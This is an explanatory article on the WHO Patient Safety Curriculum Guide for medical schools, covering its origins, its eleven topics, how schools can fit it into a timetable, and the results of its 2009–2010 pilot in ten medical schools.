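# The WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide and its adoption across countries

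## Why the WHO wrote a patient safety curriculum, 2004–2008

The WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide ("the Guide") is a free set of teaching materials from the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, for universities that train health workers. The first edition came out in 2009 and was for medical schools. The second, in 2011, also covered dentistry, midwifery, nursing and pharmacy. Patient safety means preventing avoidable harm to patients from health care, such as a wound infection caught in hospital or an operation on the wrong knee. The term also refers to the field that studies such harm.

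### Two ways to look at a mistake

An adverse event is an injury to a patient caused by care rather than by the illness. Most errors hurt nobody, and some adverse events involve no error, such as a bad reaction to a drug that the doctor chose and gave correctly.

Sometimes the two do coincide, as in a case from the WHO's *Patient Safety Curriculum Guide for Medical Schools* (2009). A 38-year-old woman comes to hospital with an itchy rash and a swollen face. She has had serious allergic reactions before, so a nurse draws 1 mg of adrenaline into a syringe and leaves it at the bedside in case the doctor asks for it. The doctor, putting a line into the woman's vein, mistakes the clear fluid for saline and flushes the line with all of it. The recommended dose is 0.3 to 0.5 mg, injected into a muscle. Her heart falls into a dangerous rhythm and she loses her pulse. The staff resuscitate her, and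 she recovers well.

Warning the doctor not to do it again would do little to prevent another such error, because the doctor never chose to inject adrenaline and the next doctor at that bedside will find the same clear fluid in the same kind of syringe. Most people's first thought, though, is that the doctor was careless. In patient safety, finding whoever made the mistake and retraining or disciplining them is called the "person approach".

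The systems approach explains errors by the conditions in which people work as well as by individual fault. Someone using it would ask why the syringe was there before anyone had ordered the drug, why a doctor could mistake it for saline, and why the doctor and nurse did not speak about it. Good answers often come from human factors, the study of how people interact with tools, tasks, colleagues and surroundings. Designers use it to make errors rarer and less harmful. In this case, a human factors engineer might want a label on every syringe, or ask nurses to name each drug aloud as they put it down.

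This way of thinking came from outside medicine. After the disasters of the 1980s in nuclear plants, spacecraft and ferries, investigators kept finding that several things had gone wrong together. The sociologist Charles Perrow had noted in 1984 that people attributed 60% to 80% of system failures to "operator error". James Reason, a British psychologist whose work the Guide draws on throughout, pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with a missing label as a hole in one slice and an absent supervisor as a hole in the next. One hole rarely causes harm, but an accident happens when the holes line up. Reason argued that managers can change working conditions more easily than they can change people.

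Reason did not excuse all unsafe conduct. He separated errors from violations, which are deliberate departures from safe procedure, such as a busy doctor's habit of not washing hands between patients. He wanted regulators to have the power to punish unsafe conduct. The Guide also warns students that systems thinking does not mean a "blame-free" culture.

In 1991 the Harvard Medical Practice Study gave the first widely known estimate of how often care injures people. It found adverse events in 3.8% of 30,195 admissions to American hospitals in 1984. Such rates depend a good deal on what reviewers count. An Australian study of admissions in 1992 found a rate of 16.6%, which fell to 10.6% when researchers recounted by the method of a US study. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated in *To Err Is Human* that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year.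 The 2026 paper *Developing a consensus patient safety curriculum for junior doctors in Taiwan* reports that the WHO now ranks patient harm as the 14th leading cause of the global burden of disease, and that around one in ten hospital patients suffer harm from care. About half of those events are preventable.

### The World Alliance for Patient Safety

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the WHO's member states, passed a resolution on patient safety in 2002. Two years later it backed a standing body to act on the resolution, the World Alliance for Patient Safety. The WHO launched the Alliance in Washington on 27 October 2004 at an event where the US health secretary and Sir Liam Donaldson, the United Kingdom's chief medical officer, took part (WHO, 2004). Donaldson later chaired the WHO's patient safety work and wrote the foreword to the Guide.

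The Alliance brought together health ministries, national safety agencies, professional associations, safety experts and patients. Donaldson and Fletcher (2006), in *The WHO World Alliance for Patient Safety*, set out its six areas of work:

- a network of patients who campaign for safety
- systems for reporting adverse events
- a common vocabulary
- the spread of known solutions
- research
- a two-year campaign on a single danger, beginning with infections that patients catch from care

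Education was not on the list, but the vocabulary work fed into the later curriculum. Donaldson and Fletcher mention an Australian study that found 119 definitions for more than 25 terms used in medication safety alone. The Guide's glossary comes from the classification that the WHO was field-testing in 2007 and 2008.

The WHO could not require universities to teach patient safety. Its members are states, and each medical school decides what to teach along with its government and whoever accredits its degrees. The WHO can advise, publish and persuade. The Alliance, which later became the WHO's Patient Safety Programme, worked that way from the start. UN News' *UN names prominent United Kingdom health expert as envoy for patient safety* (2011) reports that the Alliance had obtained pledges from 124 countries to reduce infections from health care, and that more than 1,500 hospitals used its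 surgical checklist. A government can make a pledge with little effort, but a medical school that adds a subject has to find teaching hours and someone who knows enough to teach it.

### What medical students learned before 2009

Few schools taught patient safety as a subject. The best-known evidence is a 2006 survey of doctors who run students' hospital placements in internal medicine in the United States and Canada. Only 25% reported that their school had a patient safety curriculum. The results appeared in December 2009, and American Medical News (2010) gave the number of doctors in the survey as 83.

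The same news report also cited a 2007–08 survey of 126 US medical schools by the body that accredits them. Two-thirds of the schools said that at least one required course included patient safety. This figure and the 25% can both be true, because one lecture in a required course is enough for a school to answer yes but falls well short of a curriculum. The 25% may also be somewhat low, since doctors who run placements in one specialty may not know everything that colleagues teach in the first year.

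*A national assessment on patient safety curricula in undergraduate medical education* (Jain, Aiyer and colleagues, 2020) reported that the share had risen to 45.6% in a repeat of the survey from 2012. The barriers cited most often in the repeat survey were lack of faculty time (78.1%) and lack of trained faculty (65.3%).

Students had also noticed the gap. *Putting safety on the curriculum* (BMJ, 2009) cites a 2004 survey of American graduates in which 45% called their training in quality assurance insufficient. Such self-reports may have understated the problem, since a study that tested 693 medical trainees at several institutions found that they knew little about patient safety and could not accurately judge their own knowledge.

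Where courses did exist, they were short. Nie, Li and colleagues (2011), in *Patient safety education for undergraduate medical students*, searched the literature from 1980 to the end of 2009, including three Chinese databases, and found seven studies of actual teaching among 1,481 records, five from the United States and two from the United Kingdom. The courses ran from 4 to 30 hours by the reviewers' count, and most were either optional or part of a clinical placement. The longest had 18 students. Most of the studies reported that students knew more afterwards, but only one had a control group, so the evidence that the teaching worked is thin. None of the courses covered all the accepted key areas of the field, and none of the studies named a framework behind its choice of content. Nie and colleagues recommend the WHO's Guide as a remedy. Two of them, Bruce Barraclough and Mingming Zhang,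 had sat on the group that advised on it, so the recommendation deserves some caution, though the count of seven studies is easier to trust.

Medical schools taught little patient safety partly because their timetables were already full, and adding a subject usually meant cutting another. Many teachers had never studied patient safety and did not know its literature. The WHO's Guide lists other reasons too. Medical educators were reluctant to adopt knowledge from outside medicine, such as engineers' ideas about systems. Because the profession rewards treating disease, it struggled to give credit for a "non-event", the injury that never happened. Classes about experts' mistakes also fit awkwardly into hierarchical teaching, in which an expert hands down knowledge.

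By 2007 the Association for Medical Education in Europe was calling for patient safety to be taught in every undergraduate course from the first year, but no international guidance existed on what to teach. Merrilyn Walton of the University of Sydney, who led the writing of the Guide, told the BMJ that universities lacked the capacity to develop a curriculum for such a new subject on their own, and that the Guide would help them.

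### The Australian framework

Australia had faced the same problem a few years earlier. In *Improving safety and quality* (2006), Walton and Elliott saw a major barrier in the lack of a framework describing what health professionals need to know about patient safety. The Australian Council for Safety and Quality in Health Care tried to supply one with its *National Patient Safety Education Framework* (2005), which the WHO calls the Australian Patient Safety Education Framework. Walton was the framework's content author, and Barraclough, a surgeon, chaired the council.

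The framework describes competencies rather than setting out a course. It has 22 topics in seven learning areas, such as "communicating effectively" and "working safely". For each topic, Walton's team searched the literature and listed everything a health worker might need to know or do, stopping when they found nothing new. They cut duplicates and impractical items, then sorted the rest into knowledge, skills, and behaviours and attitudes. They rewrote these lists as performance elements, which state what a person at work should understand or be able to show. The team interviewed health workers about every element, and outside experts, including Reason, checked the topics. The WHO describes the result as evidence-based, which is fair with the qualification that most of the evidence was descriptive studies, reports and expert opinion, because the field had little else.

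What a person has to learn depends on responsibility, not profession. A nurse and a newly qualified doctor share a level; so do a catering manager and a senior clinician. In the topic on involving patients and carers, the four levels look like this:

| Level | Who needs it | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone in health care, including cleaners and receptionists | Give patients and carers information when they need it |
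| 2 | Staff who treat patients under supervision, and their seniors | Communicate well and know why it matters to the relationship |
| 3 | Managers and senior clinicians | Find more ways for staff to involve patients |
| 4 | Chief executives, board members and other leaders | Plan how patients take part in designing and running services |

At level 1 of that topic, for instance, the knowledge includes how and when to call an interpreter, and the performance includes making sure a patient has understood what a worker told them.

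### From framework to curriculum

In 2008 the World Alliance sponsored a curriculum for medical students, and largely the same people worked on it. Walton led a writing team from the University of Sydney and Monash University in Melbourne, which started from an Australian framework. Barraclough chaired an expert working group with members from all six WHO regions, among them medical educators from Burundi, Argentina, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, an official from Myanmar's health ministry and a representative of the International Federation of Medical Students' Associations. Contributors from outside Australia commented on drafts, case studies and regional advice.

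The writers took the competencies that the framework sets for people who work under clinical supervision, roughly as students do on a ward, and built them into eleven topics that a school can teach together or separately. They kept 16 of the 22 Australian topics, often combining them. For example, a single topic on engaging with patients and carers covers involving patients, being honest with them after an adverse event and respecting their culture. The writers left out consent, evidence-based practice, and learning and teaching because medical schools probably covered them already, and information technology because universities and health services differed too much in their access to it. They added infection control, which the framework lacked and on which the WHO was already running a global campaign.

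Continuity of care, the safe handover of a patient from one clinician to the next, got no topic of its own either. This is slightly odd, because the framework opens with the story of Caroline Anderson, a 37-year-old Australian who died in 2001 of an infection around her spine after a caesarean delivery. A series of doctors had examined her, and the coroner thought that those who saw her after she went home had each been hasty, believing that someone else would catch any serious problem. The Guide retells her story in its first topic to illustrate continuity of care.

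The Guide recognises that a joint curriculum for all the health professions would be better, and that nursing and the allied professions needed one too. It began with medical students because one profession was enough for a first international trial. A course can also reach students before they pick up the habits of the wards. But doctors trained in patient safety still depend on nurses who feel free to speak, and the Guide advises medical schools to consider sharing some sessions with students of other professions. Donaldson's foreword mentions a plan, already under way, to adapt the material for nurses and pharmacists.

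## The 2009 guide for medical schools and how a school uses it

The first edition of the Guide has 254 pages in two parts. Part A, the Teacher's Guide, gives advice to those responsible for adding patient safety to a medical degree. Part B covers eleven topics and provides text, cases and slides for teaching them. Walton, Woodward and colleagues (2010), in *The WHO patient safety curriculum guide for medical schools*, describe the Guide as a "one-stop-shop" for teachers new to the subject.

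Sources give different dates for the guide's release. *WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide for Medical Schools Evaluation Study* (Patey, Flin and colleagues, 2011) reports that it went online in February 2009 and had more than 1,000 downloads in the next six months. The WHO's catalogue gives 10 October 2009, and the BMJ's September 2009 article describes the guide as not yet published.

February is almost certainly right for the online release. Patey's team was working for the WHO, and a web reference in Topic 10 was accessed in January 2009, so the writers were still finishing the text a few weeks earlier. October is probably when the WHO printed the book or added it to the catalogue, which would also fit the BMJ article. Dates on the WHO's website can be later than the material itself. The page for one set of slides, WHO's *Topic 05* (2010), is dated 20 February 2010, although its title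 gives 2009.

### What the Guide was for

Patey and colleagues give five aims:

- create teaching resources and distribute them worldwide, so that schools can prepare students for safe practice
- offer a guide that teachers can easily adapt to their own students
- help medical schools and universities build up the capacity to teach patient safety
- keep the material sensitive to every country's culture and usable in different education systems
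- raise awareness of the need for this teaching and win commitment to it

The Guide's own list of nine aims includes much of the same content and adds a supportive environment for students and international research on patient safety education. Neither list sets a target, such as a number of schools or a drop in patient injuries, so it is hard to say what would count as success.

The Guide is meant to be easy to adapt and culturally sensitive, within limits. Teachers may change the slides and cases, and a school without an intensive care unit should move any intensive care case to another setting. But anyone who wants to reproduce or translate the Guide needs the WHO's permission, even for non-commercial use. Its cultural sensitivity also does not extend to every local custom. Junior doctors and nurses rarely speak up when they see a senior colleague about to make an error, and the Guide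 describes this as a problem in all cultures, to varying degrees, that has to change. It leaves each teacher to judge whether the local hospitals are ready for that change.

### Part A: finding room, teachers and exam questions

Because medical timetables are full, Part A of the guide builds on what a school already teaches. It advises the school to choose its learning outcomes and then map its courses, session by session, in a table devised at the University of Sydney. Each row lists a session and its year, its existing patient safety content, what a teacher could add, and how the school teaches and examines it. In the sample row, a first-year ethics lecture already covers respect for a patient's choices and could add honesty after an adverse event.

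Mapping works because much of patient safety already belongs to other subjects. In obstetrics, staff have to match babies to mothers, and in surgery, blood to the right patient. Students can practise identifying patients correctly wherever they meet them, by asking "What is your name?" instead of "Are you John Smith?", since a confused patient may say yes to the second.

Once a school knows what it has, it can place new material in one of four ways:

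- a separate course near the end of a traditional degree, in which students learn science first and clinical work later
- a separate course spread across an integrated degree, in which students learn both together from the start
- whole sessions on patient safety inside existing subjects, such as a lecture on medication safety in therapeutics
- small elements of patient safety inside sessions on something else, such as the disposal of needles in a class on putting in a drip

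The guide suggests adding topics one at a time. A pilot can reveal problems early and gives doubtful colleagues time to get used to the idea. The guide also suggests that schools compromise and start rather than debate the contents at length.

Finding teachers may be harder than finding time. Medical schools were already short of clinicians who teach, and few of those clinicians knew how to include patient safety in their teaching. Many good doctors work safely by instinct but cannot explain what they do, perhaps because they think of "systems" as a matter for managers. Part A suggests surveying clinical teachers to see who is interested, then holding a focus group, individual meetings, a round table and a half-day or full-day seminar. It also suggests using teachers from outside the medical faculty. An engineer can teach human factors, a psychologist can explain how people behave under pressure,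 and a pharmacist can teach medication safety.

A teacher who lectures on handwashing and then skips it on the ward teaches students to skip it. Students copy what they see because they depend on senior doctors for good reports and want to fit in. The guide acknowledges that teachers will have to teach things that local hospitals do not practise, and it recommends discussing this openly with students. It includes a table of awkward situations with an "old way" and a "new way" to respond. If a senior doctor does not wash between patients, for example, the student can ask about the correct technique, quietly use it, or respectfully say something. Under the guide, students are not expected to risk their careers.

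Talking about harm at length can demoralise students. The guide therefore recommends teaching each problem together with something students can do about it. If a school has to schedule the lecture on medication errors in the second year and the practical class in the fourth, the lecturer should at least tell students that the class is coming.

Part A treats exams as part of the teaching, because students study what they expect to be tested on. A school first draws up a blueprint, a grid showing which skills it will test in which year. It then picks a format for each skill, using a scale from the American medical educator George Miller that runs from "knows" through "knows how" and "shows how" to "does". A multiple-choice paper can test whether a student knows which drugs are most often involved in errors. An objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a circuit of short simulated cases,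 is a better test of whether a student can prescribe safely. Assessing what a student actually does requires watching them at work.

The WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide warns against examining patient safety only as a separate subject, because students will then treat it as an extra. It recommends including patient safety on the mark sheet of every practical exam. For example, an examiner testing how a student takes blood would also give marks for labelling the tube correctly at the bedside.

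### The eleven topics

Each topic in Part B has enough material for a 60- to 90-minute session and follows much the same plan: what students need to know, what they need to be able to do, the text, cases, teaching ideas and suggestions for exams. The table summarizes the WHO's learning outcomes.

| Topic | Afterwards a student should be able to | For most medical teachers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What is patient safety? | Describe the harm that care causes and tell errors from violations and system failures | Partly new |
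| 2. Human factors | Spot features of a workplace that make errors likely | New |
| 3. Systems and complexity | Explain why looking at the whole system works better than blaming one person | New |
| 4. Being an effective team player | Communicate clearly, settle conflicts and include the patient in the team | Partly new |
| 5. Learning from errors | Take part in analysing an adverse event and use ways to avoid errors | Partly new |
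| 6. Managing clinical risk | Report hazards, keep good records and ask for help | Partly new |
| 7. Quality improvement | Use basic tools to measure and improve how care works | New |
| 8. Engaging with patients and carers | Obtain informed consent and describe how to be open after an adverse event | Partly new |
| 9. Infection control | Take standard precautions and encourage others to do so | Familiar |
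| 10. Invasive procedures | Follow checks that prevent operations on the wrong patient or the wrong side | Familiar |
| 11. Medication safety | Prescribe and give drugs safely, and report medication errors | Familiar |

The last three topics fit naturally into existing teaching, with infection control in microbiology, medication safety in pharmacology, and safety in invasive procedures in a surgical placement. Lecturers in those subjects already know most of the facts, but they have to learn to present a problem such as a wound infection as partly the result of a team's working habits.

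Human factors, systems and quality improvement come from engineering, psychology and manufacturing. Patey and colleagues single out human factors and quality improvement as areas that medical educators may not know. The guide advises teaching human factors in a separate session at first because the subject is likely to be new to most people. The exercises are simple. Students walk round a hospital looking at equipment, see how easily they can find the on/off switch, count the different kinds of infusion pump on one ward and ask how often staff ignore the alarms. For the topic on systems, students can follow a patient from arrival to discharge and note everyone involved.

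It is harder to borrow a teacher for quality improvement, because the guide recommends clinicians who have used the tools themselves. The basic tool is the plan-do-study-act cycle, in which a team plans a change, makes it, studies the results and decides what to do next. The topic's main example is a hospital team that set out to cut the stay after bowel surgery from 13 days to 4 within six months. Students can first try the cycle in their own lives, to improve their study habits or give up smoking.

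The WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide for Medical Schools uses handwashing to show how its topics fit together. Staff know they should wash their hands, but they forget (Topic 2) or have too many patients to find the time (Topic 3). The ward runs out of alcohol rub because a clerk did not order any, and everyone on the team is responsible for reporting it (Topic 4). A patient with an infected wound complains, and if hers is the tenth such letter in a month, the hospital can see that it has a problem (Topic 6). The hospital then has to measure the problem before it can tell whether a change has helped (Topic 7).

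The Guide allows a school to teach each topic alone, but the introduction to the last three topics says that students would benefit from learning some of the earlier ideas first, and it calls Topic 4 "essential prior learning" for all three. A school that teaches only infection control, because its microbiology course has room for it, is using the Guide in a way its design allows but against its advice on order.

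### One topic in detail: learning from errors

Topic 5, "Understanding and learning from errors", takes up ten pages of the WHO guide. Students should be able to explain the terms error, violation, near miss and hindsight bias. They should also know how people learn from errors, and they should take part in analysing an adverse event and practise ways to avoid errors.

The WHO Patient Safety Curriculum Guide for Medical Schools defines an error as doing the wrong thing when meaning to do the right thing. Following James Reason, it divides errors into two groups. Slips, such as pressing the wrong button, and lapses, such as forgetting to give a drug, happen when the plan is sound but the person does not carry it out. Mistakes happen when the person carries out the plan but the plan is wrong. A doctor makes a rule-based mistake by applying the wrong rule, for example by misdiagnosing a patient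 and giving the standard treatment for the wrong disease. Knowledge-based mistakes tend to happen when the situation is new to the doctor.

More training may help a doctor who does not know what to do, but it will do little for one who knows and forgets at the end of a long shift. A checklist is more useful for that doctor.

None of these definitions mentions the outcome. A near miss is an incident that did no harm, but the error behind it may be the same as one that kills somebody. Because of hindsight bias, people judge care more harshly once they know that the patient died.

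A teacher will have to clarify one of the four terms, "violation". The topic treats errors as unintended, but then describes violations as errors caused by a deliberate departure from a protocol. The Guide's glossary separates errors from violations, as Reason did.

The topic then covers conditions that make students and junior doctors likely to make mistakes, such as unfamiliar tasks, lack of time and poor checking. It gives the most evidence for fatigue. A 2004 study at a Boston hospital found that interns in intensive care made serious mistakes substantially more often when they frequently worked shifts of 24 hours or more. Students learn to check quickly whether they are hungry, angry, late or tired, using the reminder HALT. This advice is sensible but fits a little awkwardly in a topic about systems, because interns do not set their own working hours.

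The topic covers two methods for learning from errors. Incident reporting collects information about anything that harmed a patient or could have. Staff stop reporting if they expect blame, so the guide favours anonymous reports and quick feedback. Root cause analysis, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed for the most serious events, brings together people from several professions who know the work involved. They keep asking what happened and why until they have covered the whole process, then propose changes to it. The method assumes that the system failed, and hospitals use separate procedures to decide whether an individual should be held accountable.

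The main case is a WHO alert about vincristine, a cancer drug that staff must give only into a vein. Between 1968 and 2007 there were 55 reports of accidental injection into the spine. The alert describes four such patients, in Hong Kong, the United States, Spain and Australia, all of whom died. In Spain the vincristine arrived in a package with two other drugs, and none was labelled with how to give it. The busy specialist asked a doctor who had not done a spinal injection recently to help, and the nurse did not know the procedure. After injecting about 2 ml, the doctor noticed that the syringe was too large and stopped, but the patient died around 100 days later.

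The vincristine case is a strong one for teaching the systems approach because the accident kept happening in different countries to different people, despite years of warnings and labelling rules. The alert says to give vincristine only from a small infusion bag, which staff are unlikely to mistake for a spinal syringe. In a second, milder case, a nurse prevents harm by mentioning just before an operation that the patient is still wearing a contact lens, which the team removes before the anaesthetic.

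Numbers in the margin, up to 27, match the text to slides that a teacher can edit. Teachers should not try to show them all. Part A recommends lectures of about 45 minutes with at most four or five key points, and according to the slide notes, lectures are not usually the best way to teach patient safety. The topic includes many alternatives, such as having students keep a journal of errors they see, look for examples in newspapers or attend a meeting where doctors review deaths. A respected senior doctor can also talk about their own errors, which may do more than any slide to show students that good doctors make them.

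For exams, the topic lists multiple-choice questions, essays, case discussions and self-assessment, and suggests having students lead a mock root cause analysis. Self-assessment is an odd choice, since Part A says that students are poor judges of their own learning. The mock analysis is a better test because students have to do what the topic is meant to teach them.

### Fitting the topic into a full timetable

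A hypothetical medical school has a four-year degree and no free hours in its timetable. Its fourth-year students take a paediatrics course that includes a case of severe allergic reaction. The school uses problem-based learning, in which a small group reads about a patient with a tutor, works out what it needs to know, goes away to study, and meets again to share what it found. Each meeting lasts two hours.

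The guide suggests paediatrics as one possible place to teach Topic 5, starting with a medication error in a child. It also provides a suitable case in two versions. In the first, 15-year-old Jeremy So arrives at a clinic with noisy breathing, itching and hugely swollen lips, and students have to diagnose and treat him. The second version adds that Jeremy once reacted like this to penicillin and was told never to take it again because it could kill him. That morning, a doctor had prescribed amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a runny nose, sore throat and fever.

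The school replaces the first version with the second and sets aside half of the second meeting for the error. This is the third of the four ways to place new material, which is to add a patient safety session to an existing subject.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A boy has a severe allergic reaction | The same boy, after a doctor prescribes a drug he is allergic to |
| Second meeting | Two hours on causes, signs and treatment | One hour on these and one on the error |
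| What the school cuts | | Students' talks on the immunology of allergy, which they studied in second year; they get a handout instead |
| Teacher | A paediatrician | The same paediatrician, after a short workshop and with notes on Topic 5 |
| Written exam | A question on emergency treatment | The same question, with a part on how the error happened |
| Practical exam | Treating the reaction | The same, plus a drug chart with a prescribing error on it |

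In the new hour, students first try to classify the error, but they cannot, because the case does not include the doctor's reason for prescribing amoxicillin. If the doctor forgot to ask about allergies, it was a lapse. If the doctor did not realise that amoxicillin is a penicillin, it was a knowledge-based mistake. If everyone at the clinic skips the allergy question on busy mornings, it was a violation, and sacking one doctor would leave the habit in place. Prescribing an antibiotic at all may have been a second error, since Jeremy probably had a virus and antibiotics do not work against viruses.

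Students then run a small root cause analysis. They list questions to investigate, such as whether the clinic's records showed the allergy, whether the doctor could see them and whether a pharmacist checked the prescription. Each student proposes one change and explains how it would have stopped the drug from reaching Jeremy. The tutor can then change the story to a near miss, in which the pharmacist spots the allergy in time, and ask whether the students still think as badly of the doctor. If they judge the doctor less harshly, they have seen hindsight bias in their own thinking.

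The last few minutes cover what a student should do on a ward. The writers' table of awkward situations includes a nearly identical scene, in which a student who knows that a patient has a serious penicillin allergy sees a senior doctor prescribe penicillin. In the "old way" the student assumes that the doctor must know best, while in the "new way" the student mentions the allergy at once.

The guide sets a minimum of one hour per topic. This one-hour session leaves out fatigue and most of the checks that students can run on themselves, which the school could cover when students prepare for their first night shifts. The school also takes the hour from immunology, so it should have an answer ready for any tutor who objects, such as an exam question showing that students still know the immunology.

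The exam follows the guide's pairing of skills with assessment formats. The written part is a modified essay question. Students get a short scenario and five to ten minutes to answer, and markers have a model answer. Students might have to name two conditions that could have led to Jeremy's prescription and one change that would make a repeat less likely. The drug chart tests whether students notice an error without a prompt. It costs the school little because nobody has to watch the students do it. Students use the portfolio they keep during placements to show that they know how to report a medication error.

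### A separate course or an integrated one

The hypothetical school added no hours. A separate course covering all eleven topics, at 60 to 90 minutes each, would take 11 to 16.5 hours, not counting practice on the wards. That is within the range of the few courses Nie and colleagues found, but most schools would have to take the time from another subject.

A separate patient safety course appears by name on the timetable, so a school can easily show an accrediting body where students learn the subject. One person can run the course, and it needs only a handful of teachers who know the subject well. The drawback is that students may learn about errors in that course but still learn paediatrics as if errors did not happen there.

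The 2009 guide describes integration as ideal for learning, because students meet each idea where they will use it. But it also warns that the more a school spreads patient safety through other subjects, the more teachers it depends on and the harder the teaching is to coordinate. In the invented school, every group working on Jeremy's case has its own tutor. If a tutor lets the discussion of treatment run over, that group loses part of its hour on errors, and the timetable, which lists the session as "paediatrics", will not show the loss. A new head of paediatrics could replace the case without knowing that it provided the school's only session on learning from errors.

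The exam question gives some protection, because students will complain if nobody has taught them the answer. The guide recommends keeping a detailed record of what the school teaches, where it is taught, and how the material is examined.

The chapter on integration cites no studies comparing the two approaches, so a school has to choose largely on practical grounds. The guide allows a mixture, which looks like the best choice for most schools. Human factors and quality improvement need a few hours of their own, because very few teachers can work them into lectures on other subjects. Infection control and medication safety can go into existing courses, whose teachers already know the material. Whichever approach a school takes, its records should, according to the guide, be detailed enough for an outside observer to attend a session and see patient safety being taught.

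## The first trial, in ten medical schools, 2009–2010

The WHO commissioned and funded a team at the University of Aberdeen in Scotland to evaluate the Guide's first trial, in ten medical schools. The team had neither the time nor the budget to visit the other schools, and no outside observer sat in on the classes. The evaluation relied mostly on questionnaires that local staff gave out, collected and sent back. Patey and colleagues reported the results to the WHO in August 2011.

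The trial examined whether the Guide could help medical schools in every WHO region teach patient safety, and how the teaching affected students. Its conclusions were positive on both questions, though the evidence is stronger for the first.

### Thirteen schools start and ten finish

WHO staff recruited the schools and looked for at least one in each of WHO's six regions. Each school agreed to teach at least four of the eleven topics within a year. Topic 1, "What is patient safety?", was compulsory because it gives an overview, and schools could choose the rest. Students had to be able to answer the questionnaires in English because the team could not translate them.

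The trial ran for 16 months from September 2009. Thirteen schools joined, and ten of them, in nine countries, returned data.

| WHO region | School | Students per year (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gondar University, Ethiopia | 80 |
| Africa | Mekelle University, Ethiopia | 40 |
| Americas | University of Central Florida, United States | 41 |
| Americas | Del Salvador University, Buenos Aires, Argentina | 60 |
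| Eastern Mediterranean | King Saud bin Abdulaziz University for Health Sciences, Riyadh, Saudi Arabia | 40 |
| Europe | University of Aberdeen, United Kingdom | 180 |
| Europe | Sackler Medical School, Tel Aviv University, Israel | 40 |
| South-East Asia | Patan Academy of Health Sciences, Kathmandu, Nepal | 50 |
| South-East Asia | Maulana Azad Medical College, New Delhi, India | 180 |
| Western Pacific | Sydney Medical School, Australia | 240 |

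Two of the three schools that withdrew were in Africa and one was in the Americas, but Patey and colleagues do not name them. In September 2009 *Putting safety on the curriculum* listed ten pilot schools, including Cardiff, Hawassa in Ethiopia and Manitoba in Canada, and those three returned no data. Hawassa and Manitoba may be among the schools that withdrew. Cardiff is not, because none of the withdrawals was in Europe, so the trial may have lost other schools as well.

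Only five of the ten schools taught and evaluated four topics, and only eight returned data on the compulsory one. The schools had chosen to take part, and they could email or telephone the WHO and the Aberdeen team with questions. The schools in Florida and Kathmandu were also new, and a third was reviewing its whole curriculum, so all three may have found room for the topics more easily. An ordinary school with a full timetable would probably go more slowly.

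As part of the ethics approval, the team gave each school a random number to keep its results anonymous. Readers therefore cannot compare the Ethiopian schools with Sydney, the comparison that would matter most for a guide meant for every country.

### Why the team asked about intentions

To judge whether the course would make students practise more safely, the Aberdeen team asked some of them what they intended to do, relying on a psychological theory that links intentions to behaviour. Observing their later practice would be the best test, but the team ruled it out. It had about 15 months, and would have had to follow students across nine countries and work out which of their habits came from the course.

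This is the theory of planned behaviour, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed. As Ajzen (1991), in *Theory of planned behavior*, explains it, the more strongly people intend to do something, the more likely they are to do it. The intention depends on three things:

- attitude, meaning whether the person thinks well or badly of the action
- subjective norm, the social pressure that the person feels to do it or not to do it
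- perceived behavioural control, or how easy or difficult the person expects it to be

A student deciding whether to report a nurse she saw give the wrong drug may believe that reports prevent errors, but also think that the senior doctors would rather she kept quiet, and not know where to find the form. A class can show her the form and explain what happens to reports, but it can do much less to change the senior doctors' attitudes.

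Perceived control also affects behaviour directly, because confident people persevere. In Ajzen's example, two people are equally keen to learn to ski, and the more confident one is more likely to keep trying. But even a strong intention leads to action only if the person actually has control, which may depend on time, money, skills and other people's cooperation, and a medical student on a ward often lacks at least two of these.

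*Do self-reported intentions predict clinicians' behaviour* (Eccles, Hrisos and colleagues, 2006) reviewed ten studies that measured the intentions of 1,623 health professionals and, later, their behaviour. It concluded that intentions predict clinicians' behaviour about as well as they predict other people's. In the general research it cites, intentions account for up to about a third of the variation in behaviour, and when intentions change, behaviour tends to change by less.

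The link between intention and behaviour looks much weaker when someone other than the clinician records the behaviour. One of the ten studies comes close to testing the Aberdeen method directly, since it asked nurses in four American hospitals whether they intended to follow hand hygiene rules. Among the 120 nurses in the analysis, intention correlated at 0.39 with how often they said they had cleaned their hands, but at 0.09 with how often observers saw them do so, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

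Godin, Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues (2008), in *Healthcare professionals' intentions and behaviours*, found the same gap across a larger set of studies. Theories of this kind explained 44% of the variation in behaviour when professionals reported on themselves, but 13% when researchers used observation, records or patients' reports. The second figure may be too low, because in many of those studies researchers measured something other than what they had asked about. In one, they asked nurses about supporting women in labour and then measured how long the labour lasted. Even allowing for this, a rise in students' intentions is only weak evidence that they will act more safely, and the review excluded studies of students.

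### What students reported

For Topics 1 and 5, students rated their own knowledge and attitudes shortly before the teaching and again one to two months after it. For Topics 6, 9, 10 and 11, they read short clinical scenarios before and after the teaching and answered questions about their intentions and the beliefs behind them. For the other five topics, the team did not think it could write suitable scenarios, so it only asked students afterwards what they thought of the teaching.

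| Topic | Schools | Questionnaires | Estimated response rate | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is patient safety? | 8 | 449 before, 315 after | 51%, 36% | Self-rated knowledge rose |
| 2. Human factors | 5 | 322 after | 56% | Positive, but some students wanted it earlier |
| 3. Systems and complexity | 1 | 26 after | 65% | Mildly positive, with very mixed opinions |
| 4. Being an effective team player | 2 | 134 after | 47% | Neutral on whether students had learned anything |
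| 5. Learning from errors | 5 | 341 before, 163 after | 62%, 30% | Self-rated knowledge, confidence and intentions rose |
| 6. Managing clinical risk | 1 | 159 before, 143 after | 88%, 79% | Intentions rose |
| 7. Quality improvement | 2 | 85 after | 30% | Positive |
| 8. Engaging with patients and carers | 2 | 259 after | 50% | Mildly positive |
| 9. Infection control | 3 | 93 before, 73 after | 33%, 26% | Intentions did not change, though some beliefs did |
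| 10. Invasive procedures | 1 | 24 before, 24 after | 60%, 60% | Every measure rose |
| 11. Medication safety | 1 | 37 before, 32 after | 61%, 53% | Only confidence rose |

The response rates, which ranged from 26% to 88%, are estimates. The team did not know how many students had come to class, so it divided the number of completed questionnaires by the number of students enrolled.

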